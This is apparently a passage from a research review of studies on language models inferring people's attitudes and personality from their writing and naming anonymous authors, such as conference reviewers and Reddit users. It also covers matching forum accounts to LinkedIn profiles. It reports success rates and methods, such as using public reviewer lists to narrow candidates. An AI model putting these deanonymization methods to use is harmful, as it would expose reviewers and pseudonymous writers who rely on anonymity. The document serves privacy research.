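*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of whether a model can predict someone's opinions from what they have said. An automated interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and circumstances, and did so again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 of the questions. The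 researchers had removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| A fifth of the interview, roughly 1,300 words | 67.1% |
| The whole interview, about 6,500 words | 69.4% |
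| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The paragraph, the closest thing in this study to sparse evidence, was no more useful than always giving the most common answer. The interviews did help, but partly because they contained the answers to about one question in ten, which didn't have to be inferred. If those questions were otherwise as hard as the rest, reading the answers would account for up to four points of the interviews' nine-point advantage over demographics.

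The interview also improved accuracy much less for beliefs than for facts and behaviour. Accuracy on political attitudes rose from 62% with demographics to 67% with the interview, and on social and moral attitudes from 61% to 65%. On facts and behaviour, such as whether someone supervises others at work, it rose from 65% to 80%.

Opus 5.5's estimates of participants' party from their interviews had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the party they reported, as high as the correlation between participants' own reports two weeks apart. Participants were free to name their party in the interview. Even with such accurate estimates of party, the model got a third of participants' political attitudes wrong.

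### Personality scores

Psychologists usually describe personality with five traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait is scored on a scale, so researchers report the correlation (r) between the model's scores and the person's own questionnaire scores. An r of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The models were given each user's latest 200 posts, which averaged 17 words each. The mean correlation between the models' trait scores and the questionnaire scores was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. At 0.31, a model would rank two randomly chosen users correctly on a trait about 60% of the time, compared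 with 50% for guessing.

This is a weak result in absolute terms, but other methods did not do much better. In earlier research, a model trained specifically to predict personality from Facebook posts achieved an average correlation of 0.37. For 68 of the users, Peters and Matz also had ratings from Facebook friends, which correlated with the users' own scores at about 0.30. Much of the models' accuracy came from the first 20 posts (about 340 words).

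The topic people write about matters at least as much as the amount they write. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, 2024), people chatted with a GPT-4 chatbot that then estimated their personality traits. The mean correlation was 0.44 when the chatbot steered the conversation towards personality, 0.22 when it aimed for a natural conversation, and 0.12 when it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

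Much higher figures usually have a special explanation:

- In *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026), language models wrote life stories to match given personality profiles, and other models then recovered the profiles with correlations of about 0.65 to 0.74. As with the invented Reddit users in SynthPAI, the clues were there because a model had put them there.
- Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 for the Big Five with the full interview. They calculated it across the five traits of each person, so a model can score well just by knowing which traits people tend to rate highly. Demographics alone gave 0.73.
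- Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, reached 0.72 for conscientiousness, but only after training GPT-4.1 mini on other participants' interviews and scores. When they simply asked GPT-5 mini to rate the interviews, which averaged 2,955 words, the results were weak and inconsistent.

### The ceiling set by noisy answers

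People don't answer questionnaires with perfect consistency. Someone might rate themselves 4 out of 5 for tidiness on Monday and 3 on Thursday without having changed. The reliability of a questionnaire is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between people and not from this kind of noise. It limits how high a model can score, because nothing in a person's writing can predict random noise:

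measured correlation = correlation with the underlying trait × √reliability

If reliability is 0.8, even a perfect reader of the trait will only correlate with the questionnaire at √0.8, or about 0.89.

Attitude questions have a lower ceiling than factual ones. The reliabilities below are Hout and Hastings's estimates for the General Social Survey, as Park and colleagues report them. The last column shows the formula's result for a perfect reader.

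| Type of question | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Religious identity and beliefs | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Guns, laws, crime and police | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Public spending | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Race and immigration | 0.57 | 0.75 |

A model can match people's own consistency on a questionnaire and still have room to improve. Suppose people take a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8 twice. Their two sets of scores will correlate at about 0.8, since both contain noise. A model whose estimates correlate with the underlying trait at 0.89 will also correlate with the questionnaire at about 0.8 (0.89 × 0.89). But a model that inferred the trait perfectly would correlate with the questionnaire at 0.89. Once models reach that level, their scores will stop rising, and researchers could tell them apart only by using a more reliable questionnaire.

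Noise accounts for only a small part of the low correlations for personality inferred from social media. If the personality measure has a reliability of 0.8, GPT-4's correlation of 0.31 on Facebook posts would rise to only 0.35 with the underlying trait. Most of the shortfall must come from the model or from the posts, which may not contain much evidence of personality.

### Reading the person or repeating a stereotype

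A model could predict a writer's beliefs and personality from demographics alone. If it infers from a post that the writer is a young woman in a large city, it can give the answers typical of that group. These will be right more often than chance, but they will be the same for everyone in the group.

To separate the two, researchers can check whether the text improves on a prediction from demographics alone. In the study by Park and colleagues, the full interview improved on that prediction by nine points, but the self-written paragraph did not improve on it. The study also tested whether the model's answers agreed more with the actual person or with a prediction from age, gender, race, ideology and party. Answers based on the paragraph agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 points. Answers based on the interview and other survey responses together agreed more with the person,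 by 3.6 points. Stereotyping was therefore worse when the model had less information about the person.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found less benefit from personal information, although they used survey answers rather than free writing. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict 164 new responses, such as whether the person would share a particular article. Its accuracy, measured by how close the predictions came to the real responses, was 0.748, compared with 0.746 when it had only 14 demographic facts, including party and ideology. Random answers scored 0.629.

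The correlation across people did improve, from 0.145 to about 0.20. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen using an example of two people who have similar demographics but rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model might predict 3 for both from demographics, but 3 and 5 with personal information. Both pairs of predictions are off by one point on average, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

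In the Facebook study, GPT-4 showed signs of both stereotyping users and judging them individually. Women rated themselves slightly more agreeable than men did, and GPT-4 considerably exaggerated this difference. But when Peters and Matz adjusted the model's scores for gender, their correlations with users' own scores barely changed. Adjusting for age also made little difference. A model that had inferred only gender and age would have lost its accuracy after these adjustments, so GPT-4 must have picked up something else from the posts.

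In some of the other studies, models may have succeeded partly by identifying a person's group. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4o with guessing and with trained classifiers, but not with a prediction from demographics, so some of its success at predicting party may come from inferring religion or region. The participants in the study by Zhu and colleagues came from five separate projects, including one on firefighters and one on first-year students, and answered different interview questions. A trained model could recognize the group from the interview and predict that group's average personality. Correlations within each group would show how much this contributed.

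Stereotypes can also be wrong about the group. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models answer questions on eight issues as 640 imaginary people with given demographics, and compared their answers with surveys of real Koreans. The average error ranged from 23 to 31 percentage points across the models. Every model got the direction of the difference between demographic groups right in fewer than half of the 110 comparisons.

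### Successive models on the same data

Park and colleagues ran their study first with GPT-4o and later with Claude Opus 5.5. It is one of the few studies to test how well two model generations infer the same people's beliefs.

| Basis for the prediction | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| The whole interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Gain from the interview | 9.4 points | 9.0 points |

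The newer model was about four points more accurate, but the interview improved its accuracy no more than it had improved the older model's. The newer model was better at predicting answers in general, but apparently no better at learning about a person from what they said. The four-point difference is also hard to interpret, because the researchers used different prompts for the two models and GPT-4o was much less consistent, giving the same answer twice only 79% of the time. After a correction for inconsistency in both the models and the participants, the two models' scores were indistinguishable.

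Other comparisons also show little or no progress:

- GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on all five traits in the Facebook study, but none of the differences was statistically significant.
- Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and still got their best overall results from GPT-4.1.
- In the Korean comparison, GPT-6-Sol had an average error of 31 points and the much older GPT-4.1 mini had 30.
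- *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) had two OpenAI models look up 1,384 X accounts. The newer o3 was better than GPT-4o at inferring age but worse at inferring political orientation. The models could browse the web, so this was not a test of text alone.

There is much less evidence about beliefs than about demographics. Yukhymenko and colleagues tested 18 models on the demographics of the same invented people, while Lee and colleagues tested two models on political party, and Park and colleagues compared two on survey answers. No large study seems to have tested whether a model can predict someone's survey answers from a handful of ordinary posts. The flat results above come mostly from interviews, questionnaires and demographic profiles, so they are only indirect evidence about short texts.

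### What rewriting removes

Many people now ask a language model to polish their writing, which can remove some of the clues to their traits. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict writers' known traits from their texts. They then had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite the texts, and ran the classifiers again. The last column below gives the share of the classifier's original lead over guessing that was lost after rewriting.

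| Trait | F1, original | F1, rewritten | F1, guessing | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |

Rewriting also skewed the predictions. The classifiers labelled more writers as Democrats, including many who were Republicans, and tended to make writers seem older.

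A language model might lose less accuracy than these classifiers did. The classifiers had learned from unedited text and relied heavily on wording, while the rewriting mostly preserved the meaning. When Park and colleagues replaced each interview with a bullet-point summary, which removed the person's own way of speaking, Opus 5.5 still predicted 68.7% of survey answers, compared with 69.4% from the full transcript. Similarly, a polished version of the gardening post would still mention that the writer replaced a lawn with milkweed.

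Sourati and colleagues also found that writing has become more uniform since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts now each vary less in complexity. People's traits might therefore be harder for a model to infer from text written today than from text written ten years ago, and scores on a test that uses new texts each year could fall even if the models were improving.

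## Naming the author of a single text

Desai and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, on two open-world tasks. Given one anonymous peer review at a time, the model correctly named the reviewer for 55.5% of 15,136 reviews. It also gave the right username for 31.1% of 1,258 Reddit comments.

### The texts and the rules

Desai and colleagues gave each model a text and asked who wrote it. The model replied with a name, the observations behind it and a confidence level. It had no tools, web access, list of candidates or writing samples for comparison. The researchers also withheld account details from the models. In an early run, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had quoted the account holder's email address when naming the author of a text the account holder had written.

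The study used 18,677 texts. The authorship of the first two sets was never public:

- 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading AI conference. One of the researchers had helped to run the conference and was the only one with access to the reviews.
- 398 reviews that six people, four of them authors of the study, contributed from their own files. Of these, 132 are meta-reviews, which are usually short summaries of what the other reviewers thought.

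The other four sets appeared online after September 22, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5:

- 1,559 signed reviews from 47 journals that publish their reviews.
- 1,258 comments by 870 Reddit users in 32 forums.
- 206 short stories and novel excerpts by 187 authors.
- 120 research papers about language processing.

Fable 5.2 came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting these texts, and its training data ended in June. The recent texts cannot be in its training data or in that of Opus 5.5. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, between 8% and 28% of the recent texts appeared before the model's release, so slight contamination is possible.

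The researchers removed bylines, biographies, acknowledgements and reviewers' names. They left in citations to the writer's own work. These are a strong hint to the writer's identity, but only 106 of the 1,559 public reviews contained one. The researchers also dropped Reddit comments that mentioned the username or linked to a personal page.

Some scoring rules were generous. The researchers counted any co-author of a paper as a correct answer, and for the ICML reviews they accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. Under strict matching, Fable 5.2's score on those reviews falls from 55.5% to 50.2%.

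### Accuracy by model and type of text

The table shows the share of texts for which each model named the right author, leaving out refusals and invalid replies.

| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Contributed reviews | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Research papers | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
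| Stories | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Public reviews | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

Fable 5.2 came first on every type of text, although it ran at a higher reasoning effort than Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon, which the researchers ran on everything except the ICML reviews, scored within about two points of Argon. The order of the other models varied with the type of text. GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than Opus 5.5 on stories but named the author of only 9.3% of the contributed reviews, compared with 41.2% for Opus 5.5.

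Public reviews look like the hardest type to attribute largely because of who wrote them and how many appear to be AI-generated. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, flagged 770 of the 1,559 reviews as written by AI. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of those and 39.3% of the rest. On reviews from the *Nature* family of journals, whose reviewers tend to be prominent, it named 78% of the reviewers. Pangram also flagged 30 of the 120 papers, and excluding them raises Fable 5.2's score on papers from 46.2% to 57.3%.

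The ICML reviews date from 2020, before reviewers could use ChatGPT to write or polish their text, so reviews from a conference held today might give models fewer clues to who wrote them. Many of the 2020 reviewers will also have published more since then, and later models may have been trained on that work, which nobody trying to identify the reviewers in 2020 would have had.

Scores varied just as much within Reddit. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 79% of comments in a C++ programming forum, 50% in one about programming languages in general and 13% in one for questions to anthropologists. The researchers suggest that AI companies may favour programming forums when choosing training data. They chose the 32 forums for their long comments, so 31.1% isn't an estimate for Reddit as a whole.

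### Longer texts are easier

Fable 5.2 named the author of 4 of 29 stories under 500 words (13.8%) and 13 of 30 stories over 4,000 words (43.3%). With so few stories, the margins of error are wide, roughly 6% to 31% for the short stories and 27% to 61% for the long ones. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Length may not explain all of it. The stories included excerpts from novels, and novelists may be better known than people who publish 400-word stories online. A fairer test would cut the same long stories to different lengths.

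The contributed reviews show a similar gap. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68.4% of the ordinary reviews and 31.1% of the meta-reviews. Length is again only part of the explanation, because only two of the six people wrote meta-reviews, and a summary of other people's opinions probably contains less of its writer's own thinking.

Each Reddit comment had at least 200 words of the user's own text, about ten times the length of a typical comment in SynthPAI, the set of invented Reddit threads. The 31.1% is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could name the writer of a two-sentence comment.

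### Confident answers

Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better in some models than in others. For the four sets of recent texts combined, the table below shows how often each model stated at least 25% confidence, how often those answers were right, and how often the model named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence.

| Model | Answers with 25% confidence or more | Share of those that were right | Wrong at 80% confidence or more |
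|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 25.0% | 86.6% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 18.1% | 76.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28.7% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.7% | 52.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16.0% | 52.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.0% | 7.4% | 5.1% |

Only about 7% of Fable 5.2's answers below the 25% confidence threshold were right. Gemini 4 Argon's confidence was also informative, but it has to be interpreted differently because only about half its answers above the threshold were right, and almost none of those below it were.

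These figures depend on the mix of texts. For texts by people who have published little, the model would give fewer confident correct answers, and a larger share of its confident answers would be wrong.

A second way to check an answer is to ask the model again. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments. Its accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but it gave the same name all five times for only 404 of 1,240 comments. That name was right in 310 of the 404 cases (77%). When the model's answer changed between runs, it usually went from one wrong name to another.

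### Counting texts and counting people

The scores so far measure the share of texts whose author a model names correctly. Someone worried about their own anonymity would want to know the share of people a model can name, which can be very different.

Example – One busy user

A forum has five users. One has written eight comments, and a model correctly names the writer of all eight. The other four have written one comment each, and the model names none of them correctly. The model is right about 8 of the 12 comments, or 67%, but it has identified only one of the five users.

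The most active Reddit users wrote more of the comments and were also easier to name, so the same thing happened there to a lesser degree. The table shows Fable 5.2's results measured in three ways. For the middle column, the researchers calculated the accuracy for each person and then averaged those figures.

| Texts | Accuracy per text | Average accuracy per person | People named at least once |
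|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 31.1% | 24.1% | 26.2% |
| Stories | 32.0% | 28.1% | 28.9% |
| Public reviews | 21.4% | 21.5% | 21.7% |
| Contributed reviews | 56.0% | 49.1% | 100% |

The three figures for public reviews are almost the same because nearly every reviewer wrote just one. By contrast, six people wrote the 398 contributed reviews. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each named all six at least once, even though Opus 5.5's average accuracy per person was only 29.5%.

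People who write often are therefore at greater risk of being identified. If a model recognizes a person in 30% of their reviews, it will miss them in most reviews, but it will almost certainly name them at least once across dozens. Someone using the model would still have to work out which of its answers was right, and its stated confidence would help with that.

### What a list of names adds

ICML published a list of its 2020 reviewers, as many conferences do, so someone trying to unmask a reviewer could start from that list. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on 2,000 of the reviews, giving it the 3,672 names on the list and telling it that the reviewer was among them. The list contained no writing samples. Some reviewers had chosen not to appear on it, so the highest possible score was 84.1%.

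| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Open-world: no list | 55.4% |
| Closed-set: choose from 3,672 names | 76.1% |
| Highest possible score with the list | 84.1% |

Fable 5.2 got 76.1 of a possible 84.1 points, so it picked the right name about 90% of the time when the reviewer was on the list. A blind guess would be right 0.03% of the time.

Both tests used the same review texts, so in at least a fifth of the reviews, the text held enough evidence for Fable 5.2 to pick the reviewer from a list of thousands of people, though it had not come up with the name unaided. The open-world task requires a model to think of the right person as well as recognize them. A list removes the need to think of candidates and excludes everyone who wasn't a reviewer.

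For a conference with a public list of reviewers, 76.1% is the more realistic measure of the risk. The open-world score is a better guide for an anonymous pamphlet, because nobody has a list of everyone who might have written it. Using a list also guarantees some false accusations, since any name that Fable 5.2 chose from the list was wrong for the 15.9% of reviews whose authors had opted out.

### Earlier tests with few candidates

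Before 2026, most tests of language models used a short list of candidate authors or a pair of texts. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, Baixiang Huang, Canyu Chen and Kai Shu (2024) showed models a sample of each candidate's writing and told them to compare linguistic features. GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 84% and GPT-3.5 reached 31%, according to *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026).

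Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024), in *AIDBench*, thought that such tests were too easy. They collected research papers, blog posts, film reviews, newspaper articles and emails from the energy company Enron, and asked models which texts had the same author. Their hardest test used pairs of opinion pieces from the *Guardian*. Each pair was either by one writer on different topics or by different writers on the same topic, so a model that matched topics would get the answers wrong.

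GPT-4-turbo, the strongest model in this test, found only about half of the same-author pairs. The table shows how its precision changed with the proportion of same-author pairs. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a "same author" answer, calculated from the first two columns with Bayes' rule.

| Pairs that had the same author | Precision of a "same author" answer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
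| 75% | 90.2% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 74.2% | 2.9 |
| 25% | 45.5% | 2.5 |

The precision of 90.2% compares with 75% for always answering "same author". In all three versions, GPT-4-turbo's answer provided between 1.3 and 1.6 bits of evidence. Other models did worse. When a quarter of the pairs had the same author, GPT-3.5 was right in 21.5% of the cases where it answered "same author", and Baichuan2, a Chinese model, gave that answer for nearly every pair.

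*AIDBench* tests whether a model can compare two texts by style, not whether it can name an author. A model can be poor at comparing styles and still recognize a familiar writer, so the gap between the *AIDBench* and ICML results does not measure progress since 2024.

Habib and colleagues reported in October 2026 that three small open models failed to identify who wrote a blog post from 2004. The models received the post and a list of labels standing for the possible authors, but no samples of each candidate's writing. The best model was right 43% of the time with 3 candidates and 8% of the time with 15. Random guessing would score 33% and 7%, so the text helped them very little.

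The result is unsurprising, since a list of names without writing samples is useful only if the model recognizes the names, and the bloggers' labels were anonymous. Fable 5.2's list of ICML reviewers had no writing samples either, but it contained the real names of researchers, many of whom were mentioned in the model's training data.

### Guessing who wrote an anonymous paper

In double-blind review, reviewers don't know who wrote a paper and its authors don't know who reviewed it. The ICML test concerns the reviewers. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested whether models could identify authors. They gave models a paper's title and abstract and asked them to pick its author from five candidates. They used more than 12,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, and chose models whose training data ended before the papers came out.

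Qwen2.5-72B, an open Chinese model, ranked the right author first 42% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3 70B did so 40% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers, who each judged five machine-learning papers, managed 11%. Gloire and Mitra call this a nearly fourfold improvement on human performance.

That comparison makes the models look better than it should. Guessing at random among five candidates is right 20% of the time, and the researchers did worse, with 11 right answers out of 100. Something about the choice of candidates may have misled them, or they may have been unlucky, which is possible with so few answers. The models' 42% is about twice the score for guessing, but it is hard to say how far they outperform people.

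Results depended heavily on the other candidates. Gloire and Mitra also counted how often the right author was among the model's main suspects, the smallest set of names that together received at least half of its total confidence. The last column below shows how often a random group of the same average size would be expected to include the right author.

| Source of the other four candidates | Average number of suspects | Right author among them | Random group |
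|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in unrelated fields | 1.82 | 84% | 36% |
| Similar authors, from Semantic Scholar | 1.83 | 61% | 37% |
| Similar authors, from OpenAlex | 2.78 | 51% | 56% |

Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are databases of research papers, and OpenAlex supplied candidates whose work was closer to the author's. With those candidates, the model did no better than chance on this measure. It seems to have relied mainly on matching people to their research topics, which helps little when all five people work on the same topic.

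This result is much weaker than Fable 5.2's, but the test conditions were very different. The models were about two years older and saw only an abstract, and the correct answer was usually the paper's last author, who may not have written the abstract. Desai and colleagues gave models the full text and counted any co-author as correct.

### Equally famous authors, unequal recognition

Models don't recognize all groups of writers equally well. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models who had written or said a given quotation, without offering candidates. One of their two collections has 7,964 quotations from 2,968 people, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They matched the groups for fame, measured by the number of Google results for each person's name.

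The best models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the right person for about 25% to 27% of the quotations. All 11 models were more accurate for white authors than for Black authors of similar fame, and accuracy was generally highest for white men. Every model was also more accurate for more famous authors.

Many of these quotations will have been in the training data with the speaker's name attached, so the test measures memory more than inference. The number of Google results is also an imperfect measure of fame. If web pages about some groups were less likely to be in the training data, models would know those people less well even with the same number of search results. It would be reasonable to expect similar gaps when models identify who wrote a new text, but the quotation test does not show this directly.

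Being recognized less often is a disadvantage for authors who want credit for their words, but it makes anonymous reviewers safer. Berman and colleagues found that when models were given a quotation and its author and asked to summarize the quotation's context, they often left the author out. They did this less often for white authors.

### Matching whole accounts

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares everything in one account with a large pool of other accounts to find one that belongs to the same person. This differs from naming the author of a single text, though people often confuse the two tasks. The system combines several models with a search tool and gives no answer when its confidence is low.

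The two tasks put different people at risk. Fable 5.2 can only name writers who appeared in its training data, but a matching system can find someone who appeared in no model's training data, as long as that person has another account in the pool.

In the main experiment, the system started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The researchers knew the correct matches because these people had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from the forum. Before the test, the researchers removed those links, along with names and other direct identifiers.

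The system can decline to answer, so its results are best stated as recall at a fixed precision. The table shows the share of people it correctly identified when the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 90%, 98% or 99% of its answers were right.

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method based on listed attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
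| Similarity search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search, then a model at low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search, then a model at high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The older method adapts a well-known 2008 attack on anonymous film ratings that Netflix released. The search step also uses a language model, but only to measure how similar two accounts are. Having a model reason about the most likely matches helped most at 99% precision, where recall rose from 4.4% to 45.1%.

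Recall fell slowly as the pool grew. At 90% precision, the system found 68.3% of people in a pool of 1,000 accounts and 55.2% in the full pool of 89,000. Recall dropped 13 percentage points, although identifying someone in the larger pool requires about 6.5 more bits of information. If the trend continued, recall would be about 45% with a million accounts and 27% with 100 million, but Lermen and colleagues did not test pools that large.

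The system did far worse when the accounts contained less personal information. In another experiment, the researchers split each of 9,781 Reddit users into two accounts, one with their film reviews from a general film forum and one with their reviews from smaller film forums. Using only these reviews, the system matched 8.5% of users at 90% precision. Recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

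Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the LinkedIn result probably overstates the risk to most people. Someone who links their forum account to their professional profile isn't trying to hide, and is likely to have mentioned their job or city elsewhere. The researchers expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real cases better than the recall does.

The precision figures also assume that everyone the system looks for is in the pool. At the 90% setting, a search for 1,000 people would give about 542 right answers and 60 wrong ones. If only one person in ten had an account in the pool and the system made the same number of mistakes, it would give 54 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so more than half of its matches would be false. Under the same assumptions, the 99% setting would give about 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so only about one match in ten would be false.

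## Knowing the writer and reading the style

A model that names the author of an anonymous text may have drawn on three different kinds of knowledge or skill.

| Source of success | What the model does | What could improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the person | Matches the text to someone whose writing it met in training | More text by or about that person in the training data, or better recall of what the model has stored |
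| Knowing who works on the topic | Thinks of the few people likely to write about the subject | Newer and broader training data about the field |
| Reading style | Draws evidence from wording, syntax and punctuation | Greater skill with language in general |

Forecasters have to distinguish knowing the writer from reading the style because the two put different people at risk. Suppose a new model identifies 40% of the writers in a test and its predecessor identified 30%. If the gain came from an extra year of forum posts in the training data, it mostly affects people who posted that year. If the new model is better at reading style, the gain could extend to people who stopped posting long ago.

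Example – The wellbeing researcher

One public review in the study by Desai and colleagues contained the phrase "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and discussed whether long-run economic growth makes people happier. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer. According to the model's explanation, the subject narrowed the field to a few specialists, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax ruled out most of them. If "a few" means eight people, picking out the right one by style required about 3 bits of information. The model could use those bits only because it already had information about who the specialists were and, to some extent, how they write.

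### Exposure

Nobody outside the AI companies can search the training data of models such as Fable 5.2, so researchers estimate indirectly how much of a writer's text a model saw in training. For Reddit users, Desai and colleagues counted each person's posts and comments in the same forum from June 2025 to May 2026, just before Fable 5.2's training data ended.

| Posts and comments in that year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
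|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2.1% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| Over 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

For fiction, they used the number of ratings that an author's books had received on Goodreads, a website for readers.

| Goodreads ratings | Stories tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 71 | 4.2% | 0% |
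| Under 100 | 39 | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| 100–999 | 34 | 23.5% | 8.8% |
| 1,000–9,999 | 28 | 50.0% | 21.4% |
| 10,000 or more | 34 | 100% | 91% |

These texts were too new to have been memorized, so the pattern strongly suggests that the models had learned about the writers from older text. But that exposure may not be the whole cause, because active users differ from inactive ones in other ways. For example, someone with 500 posts in a small forum may be one of a dozen regulars, and a model that guessed the busiest regular would sometimes be right.

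Seniority had a similar effect among the six people who contributed their own reviews. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior people and 23% of those by the other four.

To estimate how prominent each ICML reviewer was in the training data, the researchers counted how often the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, a public collection of training text. This count had a correlation of 0.31 with the share of a person's reviews that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly, compared with 0.13 for the number of papers the reviewer had published and 0.11 for citations. All three correlations are weak, and Dolma is only a rough substitute for Anthropic's own data.

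### The familiarity rating

A more direct method is to ask the model how familiar the writer is. Desai and colleagues gave each model a name or username, without any text by that person, and asked for a familiarity rating from 0 to 3. They asked twice in separate conversations and averaged the ratings. The table shows how often Opus 5.5 named the right author, grouped by its familiarity rating for that author.

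| Texts | Rated below 1.5 | Rated 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.7% | 56.3% |
| Public reviews outside the *Nature* journals | 2.5% | 29.4% |
| Reddit comments | 4.2% | 43.6% |
| Research papers (best-known co-author) | 17.6% | 37.6% |

On Reddit, the familiarity rating was a better predictor than posting activity of whether the model identified an account. For Opus 5.5, the AUC (area under the curve) was 0.89 for the rating and 0.78 for posting activity. The AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen account the model identified above a randomly chosen one it didn't, with ties counting as half. A measure no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

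Among accounts with similar activity, Opus 5.5 identified 17% to 56% of those it rated familiar and at most 14% of the rest. The rating therefore helps predict which accounts the model can identify beyond what the post count predicts, perhaps because a company's training data includes only some forums.

One model's ratings of authors also predict how often another model can name them. Gemini 4 Argon named the author of 53% of the stories whose authors Opus 5.5 rated 1.5 or more, and 0.8% of the others. The ratings must therefore reflect more than one model's quirks, most likely how much text by and about the writers is online.

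However, a low rating does not guarantee anonymity. On Reddit, 70 of Argon's 126 correct answers were for accounts it had rated below 1.5, which suggests that a passage of someone's prose can bring up knowledge that the username alone does not. Little-known writers may be recognizable too. In an anecdotal report, *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026), a self-described minor internet personality, hid the name on the account and found that Claude still reliably identified the writer from the text.

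Conversely, a model can recognize a name without having learned how the person writes. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and the forum. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written them. Among accounts it had rated familiar and had identified from real comments, it named the target from at least one imitation for 74 of 166. Among those it had rated familiar but had failed to identify, it did so for 9 of 219. The model seems to have stored something about how the first group writes, or at least what they write about, but it may have stored little more than the name for most of the second group.

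### How far the topic goes

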